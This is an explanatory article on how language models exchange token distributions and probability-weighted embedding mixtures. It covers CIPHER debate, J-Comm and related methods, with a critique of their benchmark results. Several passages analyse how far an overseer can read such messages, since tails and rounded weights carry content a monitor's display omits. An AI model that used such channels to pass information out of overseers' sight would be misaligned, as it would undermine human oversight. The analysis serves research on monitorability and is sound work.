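# Token distributions and soft-token mixtures as messages between language models

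## What a language model can send instead of a sampled token

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. A program then draws one entry according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. When people connect several language models, for example to have one plan and another write code, or to have two debate a maths problem, the models normally exchange only the resulting text, which doesn't include the probabilities of the entries that weren't drawn.

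Some systems pass those probabilities on. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces CIPHER, a method in which models debate by exchanging probability-weighted averages of word vectors. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) feeds such averages back into the same model as its next input. Both belong to a wider line of work on latent communication, in which models exchange internal numbers rather than text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares eighteen such methods published by mid-July 2026. Most of them produce messages that people can't read. Messages made from token probabilities are partly readable, because each probability belongs to a piece of text that a person can look up.

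### One generation step

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the whole procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. First a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from the model's vocabulary. A common word such as "is" usually has its own token, rarer words are split into fragments such as "pre" or "cious", and single characters serve as a fallback. Each token has a number, its token ID. Vocabularies have grown considerably. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) lists 32,000 entries for Llama 2, from 2023, and 248,320 for Qwen3.5 4B, a small model from 2026.

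The model then looks up each ID in a table that holds one vector, called a token embedding, for each token. In Qwen3.5 4B, each vector has 2,560 numbers. Training sets the numbers separately for each model, so two models with the same vocabulary can have quite different tables. A stack of layers then transforms the vectors and uses a mechanism called attention to mix in information from earlier positions. The output vector at the last position is the final hidden state, h.

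To get from h back to the vocabulary, the model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token:

z = Wh

The entries of z are the logits, one raw score per token. The softmax function turns them into the next-token distribution:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. T is the temperature, which the person running the model chooses. Suppose the prompt is "She poured a cup of" and a toy vocabulary has three tokens, "tea", "coffee" and "soup", with logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 they sharpen to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to "tea", and at very high T the three tokens become almost equally likely.

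Many systems also cut the distribution before they use it. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, which in the toy case with p = 0.85 means "tea" and "coffee". In both methods the program then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one (here 0.67 and 0.33). Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) argued for top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They blamed the incoherence of freely sampled text on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together are sampled too often. A fixed k works badly because the number of reasonable continuations varies from one to hundreds depending on the prompt. The top-p set varies with it, from a single token to about a thousand.

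Truncation matters for messages as much as for text. Zhang and colleagues filter the distribution before averaging, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Comm*, keep at most ten candidates. A method described as preserving the full distribution may therefore pass on only a few weights in practice.

The amount of information to preserve varies from step to step. The usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, the toy distribution has an entropy of 1.30 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58. When entropy is close to zero, sending the full distribution conveys little more than sending its top token.

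The step ends with sampling, which picks "tea" six times in ten, and whoever receives "tea" cannot tell whether its probability was 0.6 or 0.99. According to Liu, one sampled token can convey at most log₂ V bits for a vocabulary of V entries, or about 18 bits for Qwen3.5 4B. As Liu concedes, a longer message can encode more, and a model could write "probably tea, perhaps coffee". The practical complaint is that messages are short and generated text often leaves out this uncertainty.

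### The soft token

Instead of drawing a token and looking up its embedding, a program can average the embeddings of all the tokens, each weighted by its probability:

e = Σ pᵢEᵢ

Here Eᵢ is the embedding of token i, the probabilities in this role are the mixture weights, and e is a soft token. Suppose the toy model has two-dimensional embeddings: "tea" at (1, 0), "coffee" at (0, 1) and "soup" at (1, 1). Then

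e = 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 1) = (0.7, 0.4)

The result has the same width as an ordinary embedding, so the network's first layer can take it without any change to the model. It also lies inside the region that the ordinary embeddings span. Pham and colleagues chose the average because a model trained on token embeddings might not handle a vector from outside that region. But no token has the embedding (0.7, 0.4), and ordinary training never gives the network such an input, so only experiments can show how the network responds to it.

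Papers in this literature use terms loosely. Zhang and colleagues define a "concept token" as the list of probabilities, but in their abstract they use the term for the mixture of embeddings. A person can read the probabilities directly, but not the mixture, which is a single vector.

If the toy vocabulary gains a fourth token, "water", with its embedding at (0, 0), different sets of weights can produce the same soft token, (0.7, 0.4). One set is the original weights with 0 for "water". Another is 0.3 for "tea", 0 for "coffee", 0.4 for "soup" and 0.3 for "water". The largest weight is on "tea" in the first set and on "soup" in the second, but nobody who has only the vector can tell which set produced it.

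For Qwen3.5 4B, a recipient would have to recover 248,320 token weights from the 2,560 numbers in the mixture vector, and endless combinations of weights fit those numbers. Outside knowledge narrows the possibilities. For example, knowing that only ten weights were above zero is enough in principle to exclude nearly all of these combinations, though a recipient that has the list of weights doesn't need this knowledge.

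### Messages in order of readability

The sender is the model that produces a message, and the receiver is the model that takes it as input. In Soft Thinking, the same model is both, sending a message at one step and receiving it at the next. The overseer is a person or program that tries to read the message as it passes from sender to receiver.

Sampled text is the easiest case for the overseer, who reads what the receiver reads.

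The sender can also transmit a list of token IDs with weights, such as "tea 0.6, coffee 0.3, soup 0.1". An overseer can print the list, and a receiver can multiply the weights by its own embedding table, as Wang and colleagues do to send messages from Qwen3-8B to the smaller Qwen3-4B. The sender's vector would not be usable in the other model's table and might have the wrong number of coordinates, but the list carries over as long as both models agree on which ID stands for which token. Token IDs can also label numbers that aren't next-token probabilities. The same system has a second channel that attaches 32 token IDs to readings from one of the sender's intermediate layers, and those readings measure how strongly the layer's state points in certain directions.

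An overseer who has only the mixture vector must infer which tokens went into it. Pham and colleagues do this by finding the token whose embedding is nearest. In the toy case, this search returns "tea", at a distance of 0.5, for both sets of weights above, even though "soup" has the larger weight in one of them.

A model can also send its hidden states or its key-value cache, the store of vectors that each attention layer keeps for every position so far. *Interlat*, the method of *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), passes the sender's final hidden states through a small trained adapter and inserts them among the receiver's input embeddings. Caches carry more state but depend more on the exact model, and *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses a learned transformation to transfer them between different models. Neither kind of message comes with a mapping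 from its vectors to tokens. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) points out that when a model reasons in continuous vectors, the resulting positions have no token ID.

The final hidden state can be read as the sender's prediction of the next token by multiplying it by the sender's unembedding matrix to get logits. But the receiver never performs that multiplication. It takes the hidden state itself as input, and its input space may differ from the space of the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues note that models above 7 billion parameters typically have separate input and output matrices, so that hidden states and input embeddings "reside in different spaces". A soft token differs because the program builds it from vocabulary weights.

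Soft tokens and weighted lists are therefore semi-legible. An overseer would see only the top tokens, the few with the largest weights, on a screen. These are words or pieces of words, but part of what the message conveys may be in the tail, which is all the tokens and weights below them.

### Capacity, content and use

People arguing about such messages often fail to distinguish a message's capacity (what it could carry), its content (what it does carry) and its use (what in it changes the receiver's behaviour).

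Raw capacity is easy to calculate but can greatly overstate how much information a message carries. Liu contrasts the 15 to 17 bits of a sampled token with a hidden state's raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. A list of ten tokens from Qwen3.5 4B, with 18 bits for each ID and 16 for each weight, takes up 340 bits. The soft token made from that list takes up 40,960 bits when stored at 16 bits per number. But anyone with the embedding table can compute the soft token from the list, so it carries at most 340 bits of information. Liu also calls for a theory that separates channel capacity from usable information.

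A sender can report its probabilities perfectly and still leave out what the receiver needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. When asked how likely the two are to match, each agent correctly answers 50% whichever type it has seen, so the answer conveys nothing, however many decimal places it has. If the agents exchange the connector types instead, they can tell whether the two match. On 60 test cases that mixed such checks with others, pooling the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the underlying facts gave 60. A next-token distribution has far more entries than a single yes-or-no estimate, so it may lose less information, but it can also omit facts the receiver needs.

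A receiver may ignore a message, so whether it uses the message has to be tested separately. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning on small games with a message channel. In one scenario, an agent's messages revealed what it was about to do, but the other agent's behaviour did not depend on them at all. In their terms, the first agent showed positive signaling, but the second did not show positive listening. Informative messages can arise even when no agent listens, as a by-product of the task and the network's architecture. To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues change the message and record how the other agent's choice of action shifts.

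Language models can also fail to use information in messages they take in. Chu and Shen gave a reader model, Qwen3.5-27B, a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code and asked for one entry. The model got 22 of 25 cases right, and all 25 with eight times the reasoning allowance, although the message contained everything it needed both times. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) suggests a similar problem with soft tokens, since replacing a soft token with its top token alone barely changed the model's internal representations.

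The tail of a token distribution may carry rich content that the receiver doesn't use, though further training could change that. The receiver may also respond to differences that the overseer's screen leaves out.

These messages therefore raise two separate questions: whether an overseer can translate the numbers into words that the sender's distribution favoured, and what the weights can carry beyond the top tokens. A faithful list of top tokens can settle the first question and leave the second open. For example, a list rounded to one decimal place shows "tea 0.6, coffee 0.3" whether the weights are 0.6012 and 0.2988 or 0.5987 and 0.3021, but the receiver gets the extra digits.

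## How models debate through weighted token embeddings

In a debate between language models, each model answers the same question, receives the others' answers and then answers again. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced a text version in 2023. Their debaters usually agreed within a few rounds, often on a more accurate answer than they started with. In October 2023, before most other work on latent communication, Pham and colleagues released CIPHER (Communicative Inter-Model Protocol Through Embedding Representation), which keeps this procedure but replaces the text with soft tokens. In a survey, Liu calls CIPHER the canonical example of a protocol that sends embeddings, though most later methods in the survey send hidden states or caches, which also carry some of the model's intermediate computation.

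### The procedure

Each debater starts from an ordinary text prompt with instructions, a few worked examples and the question. The program turns the prompt into token embeddings as usual. At step t, the network takes those embeddings and all the soft tokens it has produced so far, and the program turns the output into the next distribution:

p⁽ᵗ⁾ = softmax(logits(prompt, e⁽¹⁾, …, e⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) / T)

The program averages the token embeddings with these weights, appends the resulting soft token e⁽ᵗ⁾ to the input and repeats. Ordinary text generation would instead sample one token, say "tea", and continue from it. In CIPHER, if "tea" has a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.3, the network computes its next distribution from an input that is partly "tea" and partly "coffee". From the second position on, each distribution in a CIPHER message therefore continues a sequence of mixtures, which may not match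 any text the model could have written. The procedure is deterministic, so the same prompt and temperature always give the same message.

Ordinary text generation ends when the program samples the end token, a special vocabulary entry that marks the end of a response. CIPHER doesn't sample tokens, so the program finds the token embedding nearest to each new soft token and stops when the nearest one belongs to the end token, or when the response reaches a maximum length. The message is the sequence of soft tokens up to that point, with one vector per position.

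In the next round, each debater gets a new prompt with the other debater's vectors first and its own after them, both in labelled slots. The prompt includes instructions to use the other agent's solution as additional information and update the debater's own. The maths prompts illustrate this with one worked example in which the other agent is wrong, one in which the debater is wrong, and one in which both are wrong. Each debater then produces a new sequence of soft tokens, and the program repeats this process for a set number of rounds.

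After the last round, the program replaces each soft token with the nearest token in the vocabulary to produce text containing a final answer. Two debaters can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, so Pham and colleagues take the answer of the debater with the lower temperature. Only that debater has to run in the last round, so a three-round debate takes five responses. The method needs no training, but it does need direct access to the models' inputs. The debaters must also share a vocabulary, though their embedding tables may differ.

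### The reasons for averaging

Pham and colleagues argue mainly that text loses information. In their example, LLaMA2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta, works out 6 + 15 × 4 + 13 − 0 × 27. It correctly gets 60 for 15 × 4, but when it adds 6 it writes 69 instead of 66, because "9" is the most probable second digit. The correct "6" also has some probability, but the text doesn't show this, and all later steps build on 69 and lead to 82 instead of 79. A soft token would have kept some weight on "6" for both the model's next step and its debate partner. Pham and colleagues add that people don't necessarily need to understand the intermediate rounds of a debate.

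They chose a weighted average because it stays inside the convex hull of the token embeddings. This is only a weak guarantee that the network can handle it, because the unweighted average of the whole embedding table is also inside the hull and doesn't stand for any word.

Pham and colleagues also compare CIPHER to Expected SARSA, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. Ordinary SARSA estimates how good an action is from the one next action that the agent happened to sample. Expected SARSA uses the average value of all possible next actions, weighted by their probabilities, which removes the noise of sampling. The analogy holds only in part. SARSA averages values, which are the very quantities it is trying to estimate. CIPHER averages inputs, and the network then applies non-linear functions to them, so its output for a mixture generally differs from the average of its outputs for the separate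 tokens. (Similarly, the squares of 0 and 2 average 2, but the square of their average is 1.)

### Results with two copies of one model

In most of the experiments, two copies of LLaMA2-70B debate for three rounds at different temperatures. The tests are Arithmetic (expressions with six two-digit numbers), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and three multiple-choice exams from the MMLU collection. The baselines are a single answer, a majority vote over five independent answers, and text debate. Pham and colleagues tuned the temperatures for each method with Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores of earlier settings to choose the next ones to try. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

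| Test | Single answer | Vote of five | Text debate | CIPHER | Temperatures, text debate | Temperatures, CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 79.5 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 0.54, 1.00 | 0.15, 1.75 |
| GSM8K | 60.0 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.22, 0.60 |
| High-school maths | 38.3 | 41.3 | 39.4 | 41.5 | 0.30, 0.49 | 0.10, 0.82 |
| Professional psychology | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 0.01, 0.51 | 0.10, 0.20 |
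| Formal logic | 46.0 | 44.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.20 |

With the older LLaMA-65B, CIPHER also beat text debate on all five tests, by 0.9 to 4.8 points. Pham and colleagues also tried Falcon-40B-Instruct, MPT-30B and WizardMath-70B on GSM8K, and report gains of 0.5 to 3.5 points across models. Adding rounds (up to six) or debaters (up to four) slightly improved both CIPHER and text debate.

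These are small differences on small tests. Arithmetic, GSM8K and psychology had 200 test questions each, so the gain on Arithmetic amounts to about eight questions and the gain on GSM8K to two or three. On the 126-question formal logic exam, CIPHER got four more questions right. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), a study of text debate, gives a maximum 95% margin of error of 9.8 points for 100 questions. The same formula gives 6.9 points for 200. Pham and colleagues print "±0.0" next to CIPHER's scores because repeated runs are identical, but this figure does not measure how the scores would change with other questions.

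Both methods answered the same questions, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than those margins suggest. How much more depends on how often the methods disagreed, which Pham and colleagues don't report. A net gain of eight questions would be significant at the 5% level in a standard sign test only if the methods had disagreed on twelve questions or fewer.

The paper's results changed between its first and final versions, which gives some idea of how unstable they are. On GSM8K with LLaMA-65B, Pham and colleagues first reported 58.8% for CIPHER and 55.5% for text debate, a gain of 3.3 points. In the final version, the scores were 52.9% and 51.7%, a gain of 1.2 points. On Arithmetic with LLaMA2-70B, the gain was more stable, at 3.5 points in the first version and 3.9 in the final one.

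The final version describes a split for the three larger datasets, with 200 questions for tuning the temperatures and another 200 for testing. It describes no such split for high-school maths and formal logic, and CIPHER's scores on those two are the same in both versions. If the search used the test questions themselves, some of the gain there comes from picking temperatures that happened to suit those questions. The search may also have been easier for CIPHER in general, because text debate's score varies between runs, and a noisy score is harder to optimize.

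CIPHER beat text debate in all ten comparisons with the two LLaMA models, by a little over two points on average. The GSM8K result for LLaMA2-70B could easily be chance on its own, and the comparisons aren't independent, but ten out of ten would be surprising if the method made no difference. A small real advantage for these models seems more likely than not.

A bigger problem is that text debate is a weak baseline. It beat the simple vote of five in only five of the same ten comparisons. CIPHER beat the vote every time, but by just 0.2 points on high-school maths with LLaMA2-70B and on GSM8K with LLaMA-65B. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gains credited to text debate to majority voting, which on its own raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score across seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate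 only slightly beat voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) lists several more evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat a single well-prompted model or repeated sampling.

Pham and colleagues also have no baseline in which one model revises its own answer without a partner. Bertalanič and Fortuna included one in their experiment, which ran teams of ten identical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for three rounds. Models in the control condition got the same request to revise but saw no answers from peers. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the control and was no more accurate. The experiment used text debates with smaller and newer models, so the result doesn't carry over directly to CIPHER. But it means part of CIPHER's lead over a single answer could come from having a second and third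 attempt, whatever the partner sends.

### Why the debaters ran at different temperatures

On Arithmetic, accuracy ranged from roughly zero to above 80% across the temperature pairs that Pham and colleagues tried, a far larger spread than the 3.9-point gap between CIPHER and text debate. Text debate usually did best with both temperatures below 1, because at high temperatures a model samples improbable tokens and its text stops making sense. CIPHER usually did best with one low and one high temperature. The most dramatic case was Arithmetic, with temperatures of 0.15 and 1.75.

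At a temperature of 0.15, a soft token is close to an ordinary token embedding. The toy distribution of 0.6 for "tea", 0.3 for "coffee" and 0.1 for "soup" becomes 0.99, 0.01 and practically 0. At 1.75, it becomes 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. A high temperature can have a much stronger effect with a real vocabulary because so many tokens share the tail. If one token has a probability of 99% at T = 1 and the other 31,999 tokens in LLaMA 2's vocabulary share the remaining 1% equally, then at T = 1.75 the first token keeps only 14% of the weight and the tail gets 86%. This is the extreme case, since real tails are uneven, but raising the temperature always shifts weight from the most likely token to the tail.

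In CIPHER, two copies of a model with the same prompt and temperature would produce identical soft tokens, since nothing in the procedure is random. Each debater would then receive two copies of its own message. In text debate, random sampling makes the copies differ, but in CIPHER only the temperature can. Debate seems to depend on such differences, and *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* cites Du and colleagues for the finding that it helps most when the first answers are diverse and wrong in different ways. Pham and colleagues think mixed temperatures help because the debaters complement each other. The low-temperature debater concentrates on the tokens it is confident about, and the high-temperature debater gives more weight to the alternatives. That may be right, but the need for the debaters to differ is a simpler explanation, so the success of mixed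 temperatures doesn't prove that the extra weight on the alternatives gave the partner any information.

The tuned temperatures in the table also suggest that rich distributions don't explain all of the gains. On psychology and formal logic, CIPHER did best with temperatures of 0.10 and 0.20. At 0.20, a token with half the probability of the leading token gets about 3% of the leading token's weight, and at 0.10 it gets about 0.1%. Except where two tokens were almost tied, these debaters exchanged almost ordinary text. For formal logic, the text debaters used the same two temperatures.

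High temperatures make messages hard to read. As T grows, every soft token moves towards the average of the whole embedding table, whatever the question, so the nearest token is often the same one. This probably explains the transcripts printed by Pham and colleagues, who converted the vectors to text by nearest-neighbour search.

In one transcript, debaters with temperatures of 0.25 and 1.75 work on the sum 6 + 15 × 4 + 13 − 0 × 27. The low-temperature debater first answers 82, which is wrong. The high-temperature debater's message correctly works through 66 + 13 to 79, then breaks down into strings of backticks and the word "but", repeated dozens of times. In the next round, the low-temperature debater changes its answer to 79, while its partner's message is a "6" followed only by backticks. An overseer could have read the useful part of the partner's first message, so this example doesn't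 show that anything helpful passed through the tail. It also doesn't show that vectors pass on answers better than text does. In the text debate on the same sum, the debaters started with 82 and 89, so neither had a correct answer to pass on.

The other transcript, which is harder to dismiss, concerns a word problem about filling a water tank, with debaters at temperatures of 0.40 and 1.00. The high-temperature debater's messages start as readable sentences, one of them with errors, but turn into repetitions of "they" or "and" before reaching a total. The low-temperature debater gives two wrong answers and then the right one, 6,000 gallons. Weights that the transcript doesn't show may have helped it, or it may have corrected its mistake without them, as a model revising alone might have.

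A strong model can apparently tolerate a lot of noise from its partner. Pham and colleagues paired a debater with a dummy that sent nonsense generated at an extremely high temperature, and with another that sent correct answers to the wrong questions. On GSM8K, these dummies did little harm to LLaMA2-70B but hurt the much smaller LLaMA2-7B. With a partner that always sent the correct answer, the large model reached 87.8% accuracy and the small one 52.3%, so the models often answered wrongly even after receiving the correct answer. The order of the messages in the prompt also mattered when the two debaters' temperatures were far apart, but hardly at all when they were close.

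Readability thus varies within a single debate. The low-temperature debater's messages look like normal text, which Pham and colleagues give as one reason for taking the final answer from it. Its partner's messages, in which the top tokens make up the smallest share of the mixture, may be largely unreadable. Pham and colleagues describe CIPHER as interpretable through nearest-neighbour search, but this search always returns a token, even when the vector isn't especially close to any one token.

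### Mixing only at uncertain positions

If soft tokens help because they preserve uncertainty, they should matter only where the model is uncertain. To test this, Pham and colleagues had the debaters use a soft token wherever uncertainty exceeded a threshold and the single most probable token everywhere else. They measured uncertainty in two ways, as the entropy of the distribution and as one minus the largest probability. Two variants reversed the rule, using soft tokens where the model was confident and single tokens where it was uncertain. They ran these tests on Arithmetic with three pairs of LLaMA2-70B debaters, at temperatures of 0.15 and 1.75, 0.2 and 0.9, and 0.25 and 0.6.

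Using soft tokens only at uncertain positions gave nearly the same accuracy as using them everywhere. The reversed variants were much less accurate. Pham and colleagues conclude that CIPHER's advantage comes from the information it retains when the model is uncertain.

The first half of the result fits this well. In their first version, Pham and colleagues give thresholds of 0.74 for entropy and 0.9 for the other measure, which exceeds 0.9 only when even the most probable token has less than a 10% chance. The toy distribution, with 0.6 on "tea", has an entropy of 0.90 in natural logarithms, so it would count as uncertain by the entropy rule but be far from uncertain by the other. Both rules came close to full CIPHER even though they can select very different positions. For a debater at temperature 0.15 or 0.2, whose distributions are already very sharp, either rule would turn almost the whole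 message into ordinary tokens. Most of the remaining mixtures must have come from the high-temperature partner.

Their explanation fits the collapse of the reversed variants less well. A reversed message has a single token at each uncertain position and a mixture everywhere else, so it should carry at least as much information as text, which has a single token at every position. In the main experiment, text debate on Arithmetic scored only 3.9 points below CIPHER. If lost information were the only cause, the reversed variants should have lost about as much, but Pham and colleagues describe "huge performance drops". There must be another cause, perhaps that the model handled sequences that switch between mixtures and single tokens badly. They also don't report a variant with single tokens throughout, which would have shown how much the mixtures at uncertain positions added.

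On one arithmetic question, the receiver's attention in the 45th layer of LLaMA2-70B was spread evenly over the preceding positions in text debate but concentrated on a few positions in CIPHER. The debater evidently processed the two kinds of message differently. Neither this result nor the experiment with uncertain positions shows whether it drew on anything beyond the leading tokens. That experiment varied which positions had mixtures, but never which tokens went into them. The soft token at every uncertain position averaged the whole vocabulary, so the second and third candidates could have supplied all of the benefit, and the tens of thousands of tokens below them none.

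## Sending a distribution to a model with different embeddings or vocabulary

Most CIPHER debates paired two copies of one model, which share an embedding table. Passing a soft token between different models involves two embedding tables and often two vocabularies.

### Why the vector doesn't carry over

The toy sender has "tea" at (1, 0), "coffee" at (0, 1) and "soup" at (1, 1). Suppose it sends its soft token (0.7, 0.4) to a model that has "tea" at (0, 1), "coffee" at (1, 0) and "soup" at (1, 1). The receiver's token nearest to (0.7, 0.4) is "coffee", although the sender gave "tea" twice as much weight. With the receiver's embeddings, the same mixture would be (0.4, 0.7).

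The two tables are mirror images, with the same distances and angles between tokens, and each works equally well for its own model. Murphy and Brostow (2026) give the general reason in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. Transforming the vectors at one layer of a network and building the reverse transformation into the later layers leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so its internal coordinate system is arbitrary. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) attributes the mismatch between separately trained networks to accidents such as the random starting weights, and reports that the angles between vectors are nevertheless the same from one network to another.

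The vector can sometimes be translated. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the embeddings of 20,000 tokens were to one another within each of several GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. These similarities were strongly correlated between most models of the same family, even when their widths differed. Given such a match, one could fit a linear map from the sender's embedding table to the receiver's and apply it to the soft token, since mapping an average gives the same result as averaging the mapped vectors. But in the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output tables, they found high correlations only for the output tables, and soft tokens come from the input table.

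A list of token IDs and weights needs no such translation if both models have the same vocabulary.

### Averaging in the receiver's embeddings

The program takes the weights from the sender and the embeddings from the receiver:

eᴿ = Σ pᵢEᵢᴿ

In the toy case this gives the expected (0.4, 0.7). The sender still needs a second average, of its own embeddings, as the input for its next step.

Pham and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B, which share a vocabulary but have different embedding tables. The program stored both models' embeddings for every token and built each message from the receiving model's embeddings. The table shows the percentage of Arithmetic questions each model answered correctly after each round.

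| Round | LLaMA-65B, text | LLaMA-65B, CIPHER | LLaMA2-70B, text | LLaMA2-70B, CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5 | 35.0 | 73.0 | 73.5 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 60.5 | 62.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

LLaMA-65B, the weaker model, rose from 35.0% to 62.5% with CIPHER, so it could use soft tokens that came from another model's predictions. But it gained about as much from text (28.0 points, against 27.5 with CIPHER). CIPHER finished two points ahead of text, or four questions out of 200, which is a smaller lead than it had in the first round, before the models had exchanged anything. In both kinds of debate, the share of questions on which the two models agreed rose from about a third to 78%. The simplest explanation is that LLaMA-65B adopted many of the stronger model's answers, which text conveys as well as soft tokens do.

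### What J-Comm sends

J-Comm (Wang et al., released October 2026) uses receiver-side averaging for one part of its message and adds a second part that describes the sender's internal state. In the main experiments, the sender, Qwen3-8B, is instructed to plan a solution without giving the final answer. The receiver, Qwen3-4B, gets the same question and has to solve it.

The sender works in soft tokens, without writing any text. At each step, the program divides the logits by a temperature of 0.6, keeps the 30 most probable tokens and applies top-p truncation at 0.95. It then drops any token with less than a thousandth of the leading token's probability and keeps at most ten of the rest. Next it adjusts the probabilities p of these candidates, so that tokens whose embeddings point in similar directions reinforce one another:

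Kᵢⱼ = exp(cos(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) − 1)

qᵢ = pᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼpⱼ / C

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and C is the number that makes the new weights q add up to one. K is 1 for two embeddings in the same direction and 0.37 for two at right angles. In the toy case, the weight of "tea" rises from 0.6 to 0.648, "coffee" falls from 0.3 to 0.246, and "soup" rises from 0.1 to 0.106. "Tea" gains partly because any large weight reinforces itself. "Soup" gains, despite having the smallest probability, because its embedding lies between the other two.

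Wang and colleagues tested the adjustment against plain probabilities and against probabilities sharpened by squaring, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. It beat plain probabilities by 3.4 points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and by 5.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It beat squaring by 3.2 and 4.5 points. The adjustment also affects what an overseer can infer from a message, because the weights are no longer the sender's next-token probabilities, though they should be close in most cases.

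The sender takes at least 40 steps and at most 32,768. It normally stops when the end-of-thinking token has the largest weight, or after 256 steps in a row with almost no uncertainty. Only the last 400 steps go into the message.

**The H channel** uses the adjusted weights to rebuild each of these steps as a soft token in the receiver's embeddings, then rescales the vector to the average length of the receiver's token embeddings. These vectors go into the receiver's prompt in place of a written plan.

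The rescaling is there because an average of embeddings tends to be shorter than the embeddings themselves. For example, the equally weighted average of ten embeddings that have the same length and are at right angles to one another is only 0.32 times as long as each of them. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that vectors of the wrong length would attract the receiver's attention regardless of their meaning. Their method, *StateBridge*, sends final hidden states between copies of one model, and they found that these states are about 140 times as long as input embeddings in Qwen3-4B.

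But rescaling can move a soft token outside the region covered by mixtures of the token embeddings, which Pham and colleagues wanted to avoid. With the adjusted toy weights, the weighted average of the receiver's embeddings is (0.35, 0.75), and rescaling changes it to (0.48, 1.03). This is outside the region because no mixture of the receiver's three token embeddings can have a second coordinate above 1.

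**The J channel** carries information from layer 26, in the middle of the sender's network, taken just after the sender reads each soft token. It uses the Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every token, the lens estimates how a small change to the internal state would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later, averaged over many contexts. This gives one direction per token at each layer. Moving the state in the direction for "tea" makes the model more likely to produce "tea" at some point.

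J-Comm computes the cosine between the sender's state and each token's direction. It then sends the IDs of the 32 tokens with the largest cosines, along with those cosines, called readouts.

### Why readouts aren't probabilities

A list such as "tea 0.6, soup 0.4" could be mixture weights or readouts, which mean different things. Readouts range from −1 to 1, are negative when the state points away from a token's direction, and need not add up to one. They also don't divide the state into separate shares, because the directions overlap. Suppose the direction for "tea" is (1, 0), the direction for "soup" is (0.71, 0.71), and the state points exactly along "tea". The readouts are then 1 for "tea" and 0.71 for "soup", although the state contains nothing specific to soup. Since there are more tokens than dimensions, many combinations of token directions add up to the same state.

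Applying softmax to the lens's raw scores gives positive numbers that add up to one, but they aren't next-token probabilities. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the lens ranked "orange" first at a range of layers, although the model was about to write "edly".

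The readouts may also leave out most of the state. In the Claude models studied there, combinations of up to about 25 token directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the internal states. Wang and colleagues used different models and a different selection rule, so this figure doesn't apply directly to their readouts, but 32 readouts are very few for a vector with thousands of coordinates.

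The receiver looks up its own directions for the 32 IDs and solves for a vector that would give approximately the same readouts. Adding up the directions, each multiplied by its readout, would count the overlaps twice, giving (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0) in the example above. The program scales the solution and adds it to the receiver's state at layer 26, at the matching position in the message. It does this only while the receiver reads the prompt. The receiver then writes its answer as usual.

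This assumes that the same token has a comparable direction in both models. Murphy and Brostow found some support for this when they compared lens directions in 23 language models from five families. The pattern of similarities between words matched well across families, averaging 0.78 in late layers on a scale where unrelated patterns score 0 and identical ones score 1. They also used some of the words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, then used it to transfer the directions of other words. The transferred directions steered the second model 92% as well as those from an unrestricted linear map.

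### Crossing vocabularies

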